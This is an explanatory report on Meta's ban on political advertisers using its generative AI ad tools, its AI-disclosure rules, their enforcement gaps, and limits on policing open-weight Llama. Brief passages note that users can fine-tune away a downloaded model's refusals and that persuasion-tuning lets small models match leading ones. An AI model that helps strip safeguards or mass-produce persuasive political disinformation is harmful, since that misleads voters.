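# Meta's ban on political advertisers using its generative AI ad tools

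## What Meta barred in November 2023, and whom

Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram, which it owns, through a system called Ads Manager. In October 2023 it began giving more advertisers access to a set of generative AI tools in Ads Manager that write ad text and create or alter ad images. On 6 November the news agency Reuters reported that political advertisers could not use them. The ban applied only to these tools, so campaigns could still advertise on Facebook and Instagram and make their ads with other AI tools. Two days later Meta announced a separate rule requiring political advertisers to disclose certain realistic AI-made content.

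### How a political ad gets onto Facebook

An advertiser in Ads Manager creates a campaign, then an "ad set" inside it that holds the targeting, then the ad, with its text and its picture or video. The advertiser then previews the ad and switches it on. The advertiser must also declare a category for every campaign. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for software developers, lists the options as housing, employment, financial products and services, politics (including social issues and elections), or none.

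Meta's idea of a political ad is broad. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, the current policy, covers any ad that

- comes from a candidate, political figure, party or political action committee (a US body that raises and spends campaign money), or is about one, or argues for a result in an election to public office;
- concerns an election, referendum or ballot initiative, even if it only urges people to vote;
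- concerns a social issue in the place where the ad runs;
- counts as political advertising under local regulation.

The policy applies to anyone who buys an ad about a social issue, whether a charity, a shoe company or a senator.

These advertisers need Meta's authorisation before they can run ads. They must prove who they are and where they live, and in the US they must also supply an identifier such as a Federal Election Commission number or a tax ID. Meta exempts news publishers that it has identified as such. Each political ad carries a "Paid for by" line naming whoever is responsible for it, and stays in the Ad Library, Meta's public archive, for seven years. The US part of the archive held more than 18 million entries when Meta (2026) set out its plans for that year's midterm elections.

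All of this starts with the advertiser picking the right category, though Meta does look for advertisers who don't. Meta described a 24-hour hold on every new ad in its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025. During the hold, automated systems and human reviewers examine the ad's images, text, targeting and linked web page. If they find political content without a disclaimer, Meta rejects the ad or, if it is already running, takes it down and puts it in the Ad Library.

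### The tools and the note

Meta's generative AI ad tools were modest in October 2023. Rizwan (2023), in *Meta Limits Political Campaigns' Access To Its AI Ads Tools*, listed three of them for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. Background generation put new backdrops, mostly plain colours and patterns, behind a product photo, and it worked only for advertisers who used Meta's catalogue ads. Image expansion extended a picture to fit another format, so that one made for the Facebook feed could also fill an Instagram reel. Text variations reworded the advertiser's own copy in up to six ways, and the advertiser could edit or ignore the results. An example in Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* rewords a line about a cheap television as "Get your dream LED TV at an unbeatable price!"

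According to CNN's *Meta prohibits generative AI tools for political ads* (2023), the restriction applied not only to those three but also to a feature that suggested changes to an advertiser's uploads, such as adding music or 3D animation.

In the first version of its story, *Meta to bar political advertisers from using generative AI ads tools*, Reuters cited a company spokesperson and noted that Meta had not yet published anything about the decision in its advertising standards. That same night, Meta added a note to several help-centre pages about the tools. BusinessLIVE, a South African news site, carried the updated story with the text of the note. Meta wrote that advertisers in the listed categories "aren't currently permitted to use these Generative AI features". Besides politics, the list included housing, employment, credit, health, pharmaceuticals and financial services.

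Meta said the restriction would let it "better understand potential risks and build the right safeguards" for sensitive topics in regulated industries. The note does not mention election misinformation, but Meta probably had it in mind. Lawmakers had been warning about it, and a group of US senators had already introduced a bill against deepfakes in political ads. BusinessLIVE reported that Nick Clegg, Meta's top policy executive, had acknowledged a month earlier that the company's rules needed updating to deal with generative AI in political ads. Still, Meta gave the same reason for barring a Senate campaign as for barring a mortgage broker, and the word "currently" indicated that the restriction was provisional.

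Google had launched similar image tools the week before, and a spokesperson told Reuters that it would keep politics out of them by blocking a list of "political keywords" as prompts. Meta instead restricted its tools by the kind of campaign an advertiser was running. A political campaign might be able to ask Google's tool for a picture of a boarded-up high street without typing a listed word. Meta's rule would deny the same campaign even a plain blue backdrop, but only if Meta knew it was political.

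That week, Reuters first reported that TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, both barred political ads. It later corrected the line about Snap, but many copies of the story, including BusinessLIVE's, still have the original wording. According to Rizwan, Snap kept political ads out of its AI chatbot but accepted them on Snapchat itself after human fact-checking.

### Three rules that look like the ban

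The ban did not stop anyone from buying political ads, though other Meta rules do in some places. Its current policy keeps ads about state and local officials, candidates and elections out of Washington State. In the European Union, Meta has refused all political ads since 6 October 2025, except voting information placed by election authorities. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed the "unworkable requirements" of a new EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising. The regulation forbids using personal data to target political ads online unless the person concerned provided the data directly and gave separate, explicit consent. Ads outside the EU continue as before, as Sours (2025) told developers in *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics* on the day the EU ban began. European newspaper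 reports about Meta's political ad ban usually refer to the EU ban.

Meta still allowed political ads made with AI. Marketing Brew's *Meta restricts some AI use in political ads ahead of 2024 election* (2023) correctly reported at the time that the ban covered only Meta's own tools. A campaign could generate an image with any other product and upload it like a photograph, subject to the disclosure rule.

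Meta also freezes new political ads in the last week of a US election campaign, whether or not they involve AI. Ads that have been shown to at least one person before that week can keep running. Meta says people may not have time to contest new claims so close to the vote. The freeze is older than the ban and is still in use. Greenwood (2026), in *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day. Here's What to Know*, reported it for the midterms on 26 October.

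### Is the ban still in force?

It is hard to establish whether the ban is still in force. Press coverage still treated it as in effect in May 2024, and Meta has not announced an end to it since, but no current text of the ban can be found.

The ban does not appear in the Meta documents where one would expect to find it. Meta's policy on political ads, as it stood on 25 November 2026, neither permitted nor barred the use of Meta's own AI tools. The developer guide to the generative features, updated in June 2026, explains how to switch on text generation, image expansion and background generation, but lists no excluded advertisers. The guide to special ad categories sets out targeting limits for housing, jobs and finance, but does not mention AI features. Meta's plan for the 2026 midterms neither repeats the ban nor lifts it. Meta's *Eleições 2026 Inteligência Artificial*, a guide for the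 Brazilian elections, takes political advertisers through Ads Manager step by step without mentioning the ban.

Meta's disclosure rule used to cover realistic media that an advertiser had "digitally created or altered". In 2026 Meta narrowed this to media from "third-party generative AI tools". The change makes sense if political advertisers have no access to Meta's own tools. It also makes sense if they do, because Meta already labels the output of its tools automatically and would not need advertisers to declare it. The new wording perhaps slightly favours the view that the ban is still in force, but these documents do not settle the question.

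The ban matters more now than it did in 2023 because the tools have expanded greatly. By February 2025 they could create or heavily edit images and video. *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025) set out a special label position for ads in which the tools had generated a photorealistic person. In June 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026), on the trade site Social Media Today, covered new creative, testing and text-generation features. Meta added Muse Image, a model from its Superintelligence Labs, in July. Meta said the model "understands complex creative briefs the way a designer would", according to *Meta improves AI image generation tools for advertisers* (Hutchinson, 2026). By October Meta was testing further features for importing material and analysing ads, along with better conversational guidance, according to *Meta introduces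 new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* (Hutchinson, 2026).

In *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026), Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing said that some of Meta's AI enhancements are on by default and that Meta can apply them to ads built before the features existed. In 2023, a political advertiser could comply with the ban by not using a feature. When a feature is on by default, either Meta has to turn it off for political campaigns or the campaign has to notice and opt out.

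### Does the case for the ban hold up?

The argument for keeping campaigns away from these tools needs three premises:

1. The tools make misleading or closely tailored political ads cheaper.
2. Withholding them denies campaigns something they cannot easily get elsewhere.
3. Meta can tell which ads are political.

The claim about cost was weak when Meta imposed the ban. A patterned backdrop behind a product photo is not much use to a candidate, and stretching an image to fit a phone screen deceives nobody. The text tool is the exception, because it produces six versions of a message for the effort of one, which helps anyone who wants to tell different voters different things. It saves even more work when the ad system also picks the audience. According to Meta's guide, the system already does this with backgrounds, generating several and delivering the one each audience is "most likely to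 respond to". Doing the same with political messages would automate tailoring, and the campaign might never look closely at which version went to whom.

Later developments have made the premise much stronger. A tool that produces photorealistic people can produce a fake nurse with a fake grievance. The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) gave an example of such fabrication in a letter to Meta that August. A 22-year-old medical student in India used AI to invent "Emily Hart", a conservative American influencer, who drew millions of views before Instagram removed the account. The case is good evidence that AI makes political fakery easier, but it involved an account rather than an ad campaign, so it isn't evidence about Meta's ad tools in particular.

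The second premise is weak because outside tools were available in 2023 and Meta allowed their use, so a campaign that wanted a misleading image lost almost nothing. The best reply is that a tool inside Ads Manager is more convenient. It takes no extra effort, is set up for the required formats and connects directly to delivery and testing, which no outside image generator can do. But this convenience may not matter much to professionals. The agencies in Gray's report have full access to Meta's tools and are switching them off, because they want control over their clients' brands and find the output inconsistent. A presidential campaign with its own designers is probably in the same position. A town council candidate who writes ads alone would miss the help more, but people were not worried about that kind of advertiser.

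Another defence of the ban does not depend on scarcity. If Meta's system writes a false political claim, Meta has helped to make the claim as well as distribute it, and a company can reasonably decline to do that even when others will. This defence fits the note's references to safeguards rather well, but it concerns Meta's own responsibility and gives little reason to expect that voters would see fewer misleading ads.

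The third premise, that Meta can recognise a political ad, is the one researchers have tested most. Some of the errors affect advertisers who have broken no rules. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), six people made 238 attempts to place ads on Facebook in September and October 2018, shortly before the US midterms. The ads were not about the election, but some concerned subjects a hasty reviewer might mistake for politics, such as Veterans Day events and national parks. Facebook systematically blocked ads that its own policies allowed. Under the ban, a business could also lose access to the AI tools through a mistake of that kind. The audit did not test whether Facebook approves ads that break its rules, since none of these ads did.

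That opposite error seems to be the larger one. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) studied Brazil's 2018 election and found many political ads missing from the Ad Library, mainly because the advertisers had not declared them to Facebook. A few of these ads carried the disclaimer that Brazilian election law requires. Le Pochat and colleagues also examined undeclared ads in an audit for the 2022 USENIX Security conference. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites a later estimate for the EU that Meta's systems fail to detect 92.3% of undeclared political ads.

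The EU has been a harsher test since October 2025, because every political ad that runs there is one Meta failed to catch, apart from the few that election authorities may place. Two months into the prohibition, Political Capital (2025), a Hungarian research organisation, found that most political ads had gone. Some of those that remained came from the government and organisations close to it. The group then followed 14 parliamentary candidates of the ruling Fidesz party through January 2026. SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that the candidates placed 181 ads and that Meta removed 19 of them as political, or about one in ten. The ads that stayed up avoided open party branding. The sample is small and covers one party, and the researchers decided what counted as political, but disagreements over definitions could not account for a gap this wide.

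Political advertisers in the Netherlands made little effort to hide. University of Amsterdam researchers manually checked about 7,000 Dutch-language ads from early 2026 and found more than 500 from parties or local candidates. Many of these ads stayed up for almost a week. DutchNews' *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"* quotes one of the researchers, Fabio Votta, who pointed out that accounts can identify themselves to Meta as political parties, so their ads should be easy to spot. The count doesn't show what share of political ads Meta missed, because it leaves out any that Meta stopped before publication.

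According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, monitors in Cyprus found that Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political and then judged the content, without checking whether the buyer was a candidate. One candidate went on advertising after 19 violations. Outsiders may well be missing cases too. Liberties, a civil liberties group, complained that monitoring has become much harder since the platforms closed their dedicated archives of political ads in the EU. It also saw early signs of advertisers using AI-generated videos to probe the detection systems. By the last months of the Hungarian campaign, this had become routine. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026) documents a network of Facebook accounts that kept prohibited ads in almost continuous circulation, some with synthetic depictions of real candidates, using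 methods that took "little more than persistence".

Less of this applies to the ban on AI tools than the numbers imply, because the incentives differ. A Hungarian candidate who declares an ad cannot run it at all, whereas an American candidate who declares one can still run it and loses only some software that has ready substitutes. Few campaigns would risk losing their authorisation weeks before an election to use a text rewriter, so Meta can probably enforce the ban on campaigns that declare themselves without detecting anything. But an advertiser who hides an ad's political purpose may well be able to run it and use the tools, and people who set out to deceive voters have the most reason to hide it.

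## What political advertisers must disclose about AI

The ban still let campaigns upload ads made with other companies' AI, so Meta needed a disclosure rule for those ads. It announced the rule on 8 November 2023 and began applying it worldwide on 11 January 2024. *Meta Says AI Use Must be Disclosed*, a post on the law-firm blog Advertising Law Updates, notes that Google had announced a similar rule in September 2023.

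### The rule as first written

The announcement, Meta's *Helping People Understand When AI Or Digital Methods Are Used* (2023), covers photorealistic images and video and realistic-sounding audio. A political advertiser must declare such material if someone has digitally created or altered it to show

- a real person saying or doing something that person never said or did;
- a realistic person who does not exist, a realistic event that never happened, or altered footage of a real event;
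- an event that supposedly took place, when the image, video or recording is not a genuine record of it.

Advertisers must therefore disclose fake pictures even when the events they show are real. For example, an advertiser who uses an AI-generated photograph to illustrate a flood that hit a town still has to declare it.

Advertisers don't have to declare changes that are immaterial to the ad's claim. Meta's examples are resizing, cropping, colour correction and sharpening, but advertisers must declare even these if they affect the claim. For example, an advertiser can crop a rally photo to fit a phone screen without declaring it, but would probably have to declare cropping out the crowd to suggest that nobody came.

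The rule does not cover written text, so a campaign can have a chatbot write all of an ad's copy, with a separate version for each audience, without disclosing it.

The advertiser makes the declaration while setting up the ad. Meta then adds a notice to the ad and to its entry in the Ad Library. If Meta finds that an advertiser failed to make a required declaration, it rejects the ad, and repeated failures "may result in penalties", which the announcement does not specify. A declaration does not excuse a false ad. Meta said in 2023 that it would not run ads that its fact-checking partners had rated false, altered, partly false or missing context, though it has since ended fact-checking in the US.

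### Some hard cases

Fortune (2023) reported that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared an attack ad in June 2023 with AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the infectious disease expert. If the campaign had run the ad on Facebook after Meta's disclosure rule took effect, it would clearly have had to declare the images, because they looked real and showed a real person doing something he had not done.

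An advertiser wouldn't have to disclose a cartoon of the same hug, even if AI drew it, because a cartoon isn't photorealistic. But if the cartoon Trump spoke in a convincing copy of Trump's voice, the advertiser would have to disclose the audio.

Social Media Today mentioned a simulated Trump voice in another DeSantis push. The disclosure rule is harder to apply to voice cloning when the cloned voice reads out a post that the candidate really wrote. Read literally, the rule requires the advertiser to disclose the clip because the candidate never spoke those words. This seems to be the better reading, although a campaign could argue that the voice is immaterial because the words are authentic. Delivery changes meaning (a joke read in a menacing tone no longer comes across as a joke), and a listener would take the clip for a recording.

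A 2026 Texas Senate ad raises a similar problem on video. Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis and drawing in a Bible with crayons. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, wrote that the ad quotes remarks Talarico had made. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, called the monologue fabricated. Meta's rule would require a declaration either way, because the scene at the desk never happened and the rule has no exemption for satire. The ad carried an on-screen notice about AI at the 20-second mark, but to run it on Facebook or Instagram, the campaign would also have had to make a declaration to Meta.

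The 2023 rule also covered images edited without AI, such as one made by pasting Trump into Fauci's arms with ordinary photo software, because it applied to content altered "by AI or other methods". Such an image can mislead viewers just as badly as one made with AI.

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 revision limited the rule to media made or edited with third-party AI tools. The change log on Meta's policy page gives no date for the revision, but the same revision added a paragraph about automatic detection starting on 1 June 2026. Meta did not change the list of depictions.

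| Content in a political ad | 2023 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI photo of Trump hugging Fauci | Declare | Declare |
| AI cartoon without a realistic voice | No duty | No duty |
| Cloned voice reading the candidate's own written words | Probably declare | Probably declare |
| Composite photo made by hand | Declare | No duty |
| Realistic invented person made with Meta's ad tools | Declare | No duty |

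The disclosure requirement changes for composites, which are the hard case, and for other old-fashioned fakes, such as a speech slowed down to make the speaker sound drunk or a clip spliced to reverse an answer. It also changes for Meta's own tools, but that matters less because Meta labels their output anyway.

The change log gives no reason for the new wording, which may reflect what Meta can check. AI tools often leave a machine-readable trace in a file, while manual editing usually does not. But the new wording exempts deceptive ads made without AI, and a viewer who has learned to look for AI labels may mistake an unlabelled composite for a real photograph.

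Meta describes the duty more broadly on its help page, *How AI-generated images in ads are identified and labeled on Meta*, where it tells political advertisers to disclose any image, video or audio that they create or edit with AI. The page does not mention photorealism or the list of depictions, so a literal reader would disclose the cartoon. It is probably just a loose summary, since Meta's plan for the midterms still limits the duty to "certain cases". A volunteer who reads only the help page will disclose too much, which does little harm.

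### The Biden video and the rules for unpaid posts

Meta had already had problems with an AI-only rule for ordinary posts. A Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden, edited to make it look as though he was touching his adult granddaughter's chest inappropriately. Meta left it up because its manipulated media policy at the time covered only AI-made video that showed people saying things they hadn't said. The clip was edited by hand and showed an action.

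The Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta created to review its content decisions, agreed in early 2024 that the clip broke no rule, but thought the rule itself made little sense. The Board urged Meta to label media altered by AI "or other means" when it could cause harm, and to stop removing such media unless it broke another policy. In its response, *Altered Video of President Biden*, Meta agreed to keep such content up with labels and said it might use a more prominent label where the risk of deceiving the public was particularly high.

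People who post photorealistic video or realistic audio must now declare digital alteration by any method. As a result of the 2026 revision, someone who posts the Biden clip for free has to declare it, but someone who pays to run it as a political ad does not. A photorealistic AI still image must be declared in a political ad but not in a post.

The rule for posts is broader, but Meta has enforced it poorly. In October 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, examined misleading AI images on Facebook pages that posted about politics and found that none had an AI label. One image, of a fake veteran with a badly drawn American flag, had received almost 65,000 likes, comments and shares.

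The Oversight Board criticised the system again in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). A fake video of destruction in Haifa got more than 700,000 views. Six people reported it, but Meta neither reviewed nor labelled it. Meta's stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", depend on its in-house policy teams, and nobody had referred the video to those teams. The Board concluded that Meta relied too heavily on users to declare their own fakes, and asked it to publish its criteria for penalising users who don't.

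### Automatic detection and the three-dot menu

Since June 2026 Meta has also checked ads for outside AI itself, using what Pavón called "industry-standard signals" in an update to his 2025 post. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Meta names in its account of how it labels unpaid posts. An AI tool that follows the standard records a file's origin in the file's metadata, which a platform can read when someone uploads the file. When Meta detects outside AI in an ad, it adds an AI info label automatically, but the advertiser must still declare whatever the disclosure rule covers.

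This kind of detection works best when people aren't trying to hide their use of AI. A screenshot usually loses the metadata, and someone who runs an image generator on their own computer may never add any. The Oversight Board found that Meta could automatically label only still images in posts and relied on users to declare AI use in video and audio. The Board was also concerned by reports that Meta applied C2PA inconsistently even to images from its own AI tools. For ads, Meta promises detection in "ad media" in its policy, while its help page refers to ad images. If detection has the same limits in ads as in posts, it would miss both the Talarico video and a cloned voice.

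The label also gives viewers little information, because Meta applies it to any detected use of outside AI beyond minor touch-ups. A generated sunset behind a real candidate can get the same "AI info" label as a fake photograph of a bribe. A political advertiser's declaration is more useful to viewers, because advertisers must make one only when the content depicts something false or invented.

Viewers also have to look for the label, which Meta puts on a screen called "About this ad", inside the three-dot menu in the ad's top right-hand corner. Pavón said experts, advertisers and others had asked for "a central place to find relevant information about an ad". He called the menu a natural choice because people already go there for "Why am I seeing this ad?"

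That reasoning works for a journalist or a curious voter who has decided to investigate an ad, but most people scroll past ads. Few are likely to open a menu unless they already suspect something, and those people need the label least. Pavón's post gives no figures on how often people open the menu. In 2025 Meta put the label beside the word "Sponsored" whenever its tools had produced a photorealistic person, and its help page says a label still sometimes appears there. The Oversight Board, discussing posts rather than ads, asked Meta to make details of a file's origin "clearly and consistently visible". A label inside a menu is hard to reconcile with that standard, and the critics seem to have the stronger argument.

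### Do advertisers comply?

Nobody outside Meta can easily measure compliance. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) described how their team at New York University tried to collect examples of AI in the 2024 US campaigns. The spreadsheet of political ads that researchers can download from the Ad Library had no column for AI, so the team had to check ads by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created". Their archive of 71 examples from all sources included county and state campaigns that had declared digital creation in their video ads on Meta, so some advertisers did follow the rule. The team suggested adding a yes-or-no field for AI to the data, which would make a proper audit possible.

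The clearest violations come from fraudsters. In its October 2025 report *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, identified 63 scam advertisers that had run more than 150,000 ads in Meta's political category and spent $49 million. One ad altered Trump's Rose Garden speech of 2 April 2025 so that he seemed to promise every American $5,000. The ad cost at most $3,000, targeted people over 65 and reached an estimated audience of more than a million. In another ad from the same advertiser, Elon Musk seemed to make a similar promise. The group found no AI disclosure on either ad.

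These advertisers had categorized their ads as political, which is supposed to bring extra scrutiny. Meta eventually removed the two deepfakes under its rules on deceptive business practices. It had removed ads from all 63 advertisers within the previous year, yet 30 of them were still advertising at the end of September. The investigation is good evidence that a brazen deepfake can pass Meta's review without being disclosed. It doesn't show how often ordinary campaigns break the rule, because the group was looking for scams and discussed disclosure for only one advertiser.

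Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) conducted a larger study of campaigns, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, which did not cover Meta's ads. They collected websites, emails and posts on X from US candidates between 2023 and 2025, starting from a list of 12,977 names. Detection software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-made. The researchers checked 505 posts on X with flagged images and found no disclosure by the candidate or by X on any of them.

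The image detector behind that result was not very accurate. In a test on 340 images, half of them AI-made, it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the images that weren't. If it did as badly on campaign photographs, false alarms alone could account for all the images it flagged. But campaign photographs may be easier to judge than the test images, and the detector also missed many AI images, so candidates may still have been using AI. Even so, some of the 505 posts, perhaps many, may have contained ordinary photographs with nothing to disclose.

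About half of US states have rules on deceptive AI in elections, but Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall association between these laws and the amount of AI content that candidates produced. Federal candidates under such laws used slightly less, but the researchers did not attribute this to the laws. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so a campaign can use plenty of AI and still comply.

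### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI in their advertising in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, found that less than $50,000 was spent on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns. Rogelberg reported that by 11 October 2026 the group had counted 220 videos made at least partly with AI, with more than $137 million spent on them. Dale Leal's lower figures, more than 200 ads and $100 million, came from an earlier estimate by Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors. Spending on all campaign ads exceeded $10 billion, so AI-made ads accounted for a little over 1% of the total.

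These figures cover more than Facebook and Instagram. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), which put the total in early September at 164 ads and just under $80 million, explains that the project's list covers broadcast television, streaming television and digital platforms. The project's "digital" spending figures combine Meta, Google, Snapchat and X. Much of the $137 million may have gone to television stations, where Meta's rule doesn't apply.

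More than 70% of the videos in the October count had no AI disclaimer, but not all of them necessarily broke Meta's rule. Some may never have run on Meta, and the project counts any use of AI it can identify, including a generated handshake in place of stock footage, which may be immaterial to an ad's claim. The real share without a disclaimer may also be higher, because the project finds some AI ads by searching for disclaimers, so its list probably contains too many ads that disclose. The project says its count is certainly too low, because viewers often can't tell whether an ad used AI.

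Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. Ridout attributed this to the party's more favorable view of the technology. Campaigns had earlier avoided AI because they feared a backlash, according to research cited by PolitiFact. PolitiFact also quoted a policy analyst who said the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had made it seem normal.

### Do the labels change anyone's mind?

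Even if every campaign complied and every viewer saw the label, it might do little to make the ads less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, a 2025 experiment, gave people political messages about policies and told some that an AI had written them and others that a human had. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were, though older participants reacted more negatively to it than to the human label.

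The experiment used written arguments, which Meta's rule doesn't cover. Labels may matter more for pictures, because a photograph of a hug loses its point if the hug never happened, while an argument for a tax cut can be just as good whoever wrote it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Conrad and colleagues, in which an AI warning did affect how much people trusted AI-generated political images. All the images in that experiment were AI-generated, so it could not test the effect of labeling a genuine photograph.

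The 2026 study recorded brain activity while people looked at faces labelled as real or AI-made. The labels affected signals associated with categorising and re-evaluating a face, but not the signal associated with emotional response. Viewing faces in a laboratory is only loosely comparable to watching attack ads. But if attack ads work the same way, a voter could read the label, accept that the picture is fake, and still feel the disgust it was designed to provoke. Ridout similarly warned Rogelberg that voters who recognise a midterm ad as AI may still be influenced by the misinformation in it.

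## Llama's licence and the limits of enforcing it

In July 2023, four months before the ban, Meta released Llama 2, a language model that people could download and run themselves. A campaign barred from the text tool in Ads Manager could still use Llama to write its ads, and Meta's only rules for that use were in Llama's licence.

### Why Meta can't see what people do with Llama

Llama is an open-weight model. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training produced, and Meta publishes them as files. Software on the user's computer loads the files, uses the weights to work out which word is likely to come next after a prompt, adds that word and repeats the process. The computer doesn't need an internet connection for any of this, and it sends nothing to Meta.

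Every ChatGPT prompt goes to OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can record it, refuse it or close the user's account. Meta does not have this control over downloaded copies of Llama. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company "cannot access, view, or use" a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless the user publishes them or gives them to Meta. Users can also copy the model's files to other machines, and Meta cannot delete those files or make anyone install a corrected version.

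Many people rent Llama from a hosting company such as Amazon or Groq instead of running it themselves. The host runs the model and can add its own terms, so a company other than Meta may be able to spot abuse.

### What the licence forbids

Llama's licence requires users to follow an acceptable use policy. In Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, the rules that matter most for elections come under a general ban on intentionally deceiving or misleading people. Users may not use the model for

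- fraud or disinformation;
- defamation;
- spam;
- impersonating someone without consent or a legal right;
- representing its output as human-generated;
- fake online engagement, such as fake reviews.

Meta kept this list for Llama 3 and later versions, including the latest, which is covered by the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. No version of the policy forbids political campaigning or tailored persuasion as such. The closest clause bars processing or inferring sensitive personal information without the legal right to do so. It could apply to a campaign that infers individual voters' illnesses, but not to one that writes a message for nurses in general. OpenAI's rules, by contrast, prohibited candidates from using its tools to generate ads, according to a Washington Post investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026).

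Meta's FAQ defines disinformation broadly enough to include accurate information presented in a way that leads to a false conclusion. A campaign that quotes one bad month of real crime figures to suggest a long rise could therefore break the rule. The definition also covers false information that "does" mislead people, which, read alone, would include honest mistakes. But the rule sits under a heading about intentional deception, so it probably applies only when someone means to mislead.

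The clause about human-generated output is harder to apply. A candidate who signs a fundraising email that Llama wrote probably doesn't break the rule, because most voters know that staff write these emails and take the signature mainly to mean that the candidate stands behind the words. If the email begins "I sat down at my kitchen table last night to write to you", it probably does break the rule. The clause doesn't require anyone to label Llama's output, so a campaign that doesn't mention its use of AI seems to comply.

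### What Meta can do about a breach

Some enforcement is built into the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers train their models to refuse requests that their policies forbid, and notes that the risks Meta listed when it trained Llama 2 correspond to the policy in its licence. But users can train a downloaded model further, which may remove those refusals. Training based on the policy is also unlikely to make Llama refuse ordinary campaign work, which the policy allows.

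Beyond that, Meta depends on people reporting violations. It asks them to do so in its policies and gives addresses for reports. A reader who comes across a fake news story can report the story but usually can't tell which model wrote it.

If Meta learns of a breach, it can sue the user or end their licence, which would require them to delete the model. For a contract claim, Meta would have to identify the defendant and show that the output came from Llama. A copyright claim would raise the unsettled question of whether copyright protects model weights. Meta asks people who download Llama 2 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, for their contact information, but this helps only if they give real details and don't pass the files on. These remedies could worry a political consultancy with money and a reputation to lose, but they are close to useless against a covert operator abroad.

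Meta has more power when the output reaches Facebook or Instagram, because there it can remove posts, ads and accounts without proving which model anyone used. It can't do this on other websites, or in emails and text messages.

There appears to be no public record of Meta suing a Llama user or ending a licence over the deception rules. Meta may have acted privately, but there is little reason to think the licence has stopped many people.

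Companies that run their models on their own servers have more ways to enforce their rules. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that were promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators started with AI-written social media posts and found a website of copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using its model Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to slow, suspend or end a user's access. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* that OpenAI also ran a "war room" during the midterms to watch for misuse. Meta could do the same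 for AI services it runs itself, but not for Llama on someone else's computer.

### Two documented cases

The clearest political case is CopyCop, a Russian-linked network of fake news websites. The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that the network had created at least 200 new sites since March and was producing articles with its own models, built on Llama 3. CopyCop had earlier used OpenAI's models, and once it ran its own, it no longer had to worry about a Western company closing its account.

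Producing fake news clearly breaches Llama's policy, but the people running CopyCop were already hiding their identities and presumably didn't care about a licence. The case is good evidence that covert operators find open-weight models useful. It doesn't show that Llama made the articles more convincing, or that CopyCop would have struggled without it, since other companies also publish open-weight models.

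In the other case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama. Meta's policy forbids military use, and a Meta executive told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized". Meta also played down the importance of a single, outdated model, given how heavily China was investing in its own AI.

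The licence should have been easy to enforce in this case, because the researchers had described their work in a published paper. Even so, Meta's public response was to object. A few days later it announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so Meta could waive its military ban for users it approved of. It still invites government agencies and others who want to use Llama for a forbidden purpose to apply for permission case by case.

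### How persuasive can a small open model be?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested how well AI models change political opinions. Its three experiments covered 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then had a conversation with a model that tried to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

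Further training to make a model persuasive increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point. The most effective method of further training used a second model to choose the most persuasive of several replies. It helped a small version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, roughly match GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. So a group that can't afford a huge model, or doesn't want to depend on a company that could cut it off, may not lose much persuasive power by using a small one.

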